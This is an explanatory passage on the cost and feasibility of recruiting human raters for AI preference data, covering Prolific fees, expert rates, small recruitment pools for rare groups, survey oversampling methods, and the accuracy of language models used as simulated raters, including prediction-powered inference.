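Prolific, the recruitment site used for PRISM, adds a fee of 42.857% to participants' pay for companies and 33.3% for universities and nonprofits, according to its pricing page. It recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour, which costs a company $17.14 with the fee. At that rate, the 50 cents assumed for a label buys 1 minute and 45 seconds of a rater's time, and the 20 cents for screening buys 42 seconds.

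Prolific doesn't charge for filtering participants by traits it already has on record, so a rare group costs no more to recruit than a common one, as long as enough members are available. To filter by anything else, such as whether people want religious answers, a developer has to write a custom screener and pay a small amount to everyone who fails it.

Prolific also offers representative samples at no extra fee, but only for the United Kingdom and the United States and with at least 300 participants. A half-hour study of that size would cost a company about $2,570 and include around six people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Prolific's algorithm includes at least one participant from each subgroup, so a very small subgroup may have only one.

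Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They estimated the cost of the 1,500 participants at about £14,850, or £9.90 each. That is about 55 pence for each of the 27,172 sets of responses that participants scored, and it also covered a survey and writing the prompts. Zhang and colleagues paid much more for Community Alignment, hiring raters through a data-labeling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country.

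Experts cost even more. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI systems, says its average rate is $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, the $10 assumed earlier for an expert label buys about seven minutes of work. Mercor's listings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. On December 5, 2026, the median of 3,262 rates a job board had collected was $50 an hour (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*).

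Prices for similar work also vary widely. The same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, and another advertising $24. Developers pay the platform's margin on top of these advertised rates. With a gap this large, choosing a supplier can affect the budget more than choosing the best allocation.

The best number of labels per person falls as the price of a label rises. For example, if ρ = 0.1 and it costs $10 to find an expert and $10 for each label, the formula gives three labels per expert.

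### When the pool runs out before the money

The cost formula assumes that a developer can always find another rater by screening more people, which was often false in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues required fluent English and, to avoid recruiting mostly expatriates, looked for people living in their country of birth. About 100,600 Prolific workers met both conditions, and 69% of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

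| Recruitment study | Eligible workers | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36,205 | 386 |
| New Zealand | 389 | 77 |
| Israel | 272 | 61 |
| Denmark | 65 | 15 |
| Asia | 32 | 18 |
| Iceland | 11 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 6 | 2 |

Hiring every eligible worker in the Asian, Icelandic and Luxembourg studies would have cost about £485 at £9.90 each, and spending more could not have added any workers. Even if all six workers in Luxembourg had answered questions for weeks, their labels would have amounted to at most 60 effective labels with ρ = 0.1, which leaves a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. A group that makes up 2% of Danish workers would have about one member in the Danish pool.

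A developer can avoid paying for screening again by keeping in touch with the rare raters it has already found. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned for a second study. But returning raters only provide more labels, so the pool still limits how many different rare raters a developer can recruit.

Reaching new people means looking outside the platform. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) describes several approaches, including combining incomplete lists of a group's members and reusing samples from other surveys. Kalton and Anderson also describe snowballing, in which known members name others. This can be cheap, but people tend to name others like themselves, so the new raters may share the first raters' views.

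Another approach is to recruit more heavily where the group is concentrated, but this helps only modestly unless most of the group lives there. Kalton and Anderson consider a group that makes up 5% of a population. One area holds 5% of the population, and half of its residents belong to the group. Sampling that area at the best rate reduces the variance of the group's estimated average by only 28%, because half the group lives elsewhere.

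Researchers can also screen in two phases, with a cheap question for everyone and then an expensive check for those who seem likely to qualify. Kalton and Anderson cite advice to use two phases only when the check costs at least 6 times as much as the question, and preferably 40 times or more. They worry most about members of the rare group whom the question wrongly excludes, since the check removes people who passed the question by mistake.

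A developer with only one screener has no such protection, and false positives can be the bigger problem. In the earlier example, three comparisons put 4% of people in the wrong camp. That error is minor when the camps are equal in size. But if only 2% of people want religious answers, about 3.9% of the population would pass the screener by mistake and only 1.9% correctly. Two thirds of the recruits would then belong to the majority, and the developer would have paid $75 for each true member.

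### Simulated raters

Language models can act as raters at almost no cost. In the TikTok study described earlier, a label from a model cost about 0.12 cents. Researchers can also prompt a model to answer as a member of any group without recruiting or screening anyone, but the answers may not be useful.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study in which 530 returning PRISM participants each talked to four language models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes. They also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated wishes for AI. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the person's real conversations, and in the other, it ranked them after holding its own.

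| Who ranked the models | Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | Agreement with the person's ranking (Kendall's τ) | Same favorite as the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading real conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32% |
| The same person, using ratings | – | 0.57 | 69% |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. A value of 0.22 means GPT-4o ordered 61% of pairs as the person did, compared with 50% by guessing. The simulation was therefore good at predicting which models people liked overall but poor at predicting what a particular person liked. Even the overall result is based on only four models, and GPT-4o put the top two in the wrong order when it read the real conversations.

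Some of the errors are easy to correct. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the model in the last position best 7% of the time, whereas people only slightly preferred one position. The researchers randomized the order, which keeps this bias from favoring any model, though the bias still adds noise.

The narrow range of topics is harder to fix. Simulated users preferred general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while real users also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users' conversations were also much more alike than those of real users. A developer who let simulated raters write the prompts would miss some of the subjects on which people disagree most. The simulation used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer simulators may do better.

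Using many models instead of one does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models questions from three tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had already been answered by 100 people. They measured how closely the models' votes matched the share of people who gave each answer. The 32 models did as well as 2.3, 3.4 and 3.8 randomly chosen people on the three tasks. On judgments of toxic comments, a different panel of 32 models did as well as 1.5 people.

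Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would replace the labels of no more than four people on any of the three inference tasks. At the prices used here, 32 model labels cost about 4 cents and replace $0.75 to $1.90 worth of labels from the public. Model labels are therefore a cheap way to get a rough estimate, but a developer can't get a better estimate by buying more of them.

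### Are rare groups the hardest to simulate?

Simulation would save the most money on groups that are expensive to recruit, so it matters whether it represents them accurately. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites evidence that models favor dominant viewpoints and understate differences within smaller countries and subgroups. Lai and colleagues found that on three of their four datasets, models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, where PRISM could recruit in only one country.

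But groups that are hard to recruit are not always hard to simulate. The same models agreed most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, although PRISM's pool had only about 1,900 eligible workers in Australia and New Zealand, compared with nearly 6,600 in South Africa. Earlier research cited in *Population Fidelity* found that the groups a model misrepresents vary arbitrarily with the model and the topic. So a developer can't assume that simulations fail only for rare groups, or apply the same correction to every model and topic.

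No study described here measures simulation error against the cost of recruiting each group. The two experiments above compare models with individuals or with people as a whole, rather than with each group. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check how evenly accuracy is spread across populations.

A model can match the overall average and still be wrong about every group. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group prefer a response, a model that predicts 50% for everyone gets the average right but is off by 40 percentage points for each group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) therefore compares models with each group's answers separately.

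Tests of whether a model can replace raters may favor models that ignore minority views. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), ten raters were split into a larger and a smaller group with different views, and a model passed if its labels agreed well enough with those of the whole pool. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, even when its labels were somewhat noisier than the raters', while a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. To find out whether a model represents a rare group, a developer has to recruit some of its members and compare the model's labels with theirs.

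More realistic simulation often also requires recruiting people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes two ways to make simulated people more realistic: training on survey answers and interviewing the people to be simulated. Both use data from individual respondents, so somebody has to find those respondents first.

A safer use of simulation is to add to human labels instead of replacing them. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) argues that synthetic answers cannot support conclusions about a population unless human answers correct them. In prediction-powered inference, a developer has a model predict the labels for a large number of comparisons and buys human labels for a small random sample of them. The estimate is

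average prediction + average of (human label − prediction) in the sample.

If the model is too favorable to secular answers by 10 points, the second term is about −10 points and removes the bias. The correction still has sampling error, so the method saves money only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. Suppose predictions explain 30% of the variance in the majority's labels but only 5% in the rare group's. With enough predictions, 100 human labels then give the same precision as about 143 labels without predictions for the majority, but only about 105 for the rare group, whose labels cost the most.

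This also changes how to divide the human labels. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the method to classical survey sampling, and the classical allocation rule still applies if it uses the standard deviation of the prediction errors. In the example, the ratio of rare-group to majority human labels should be about 16% higher than without the model.
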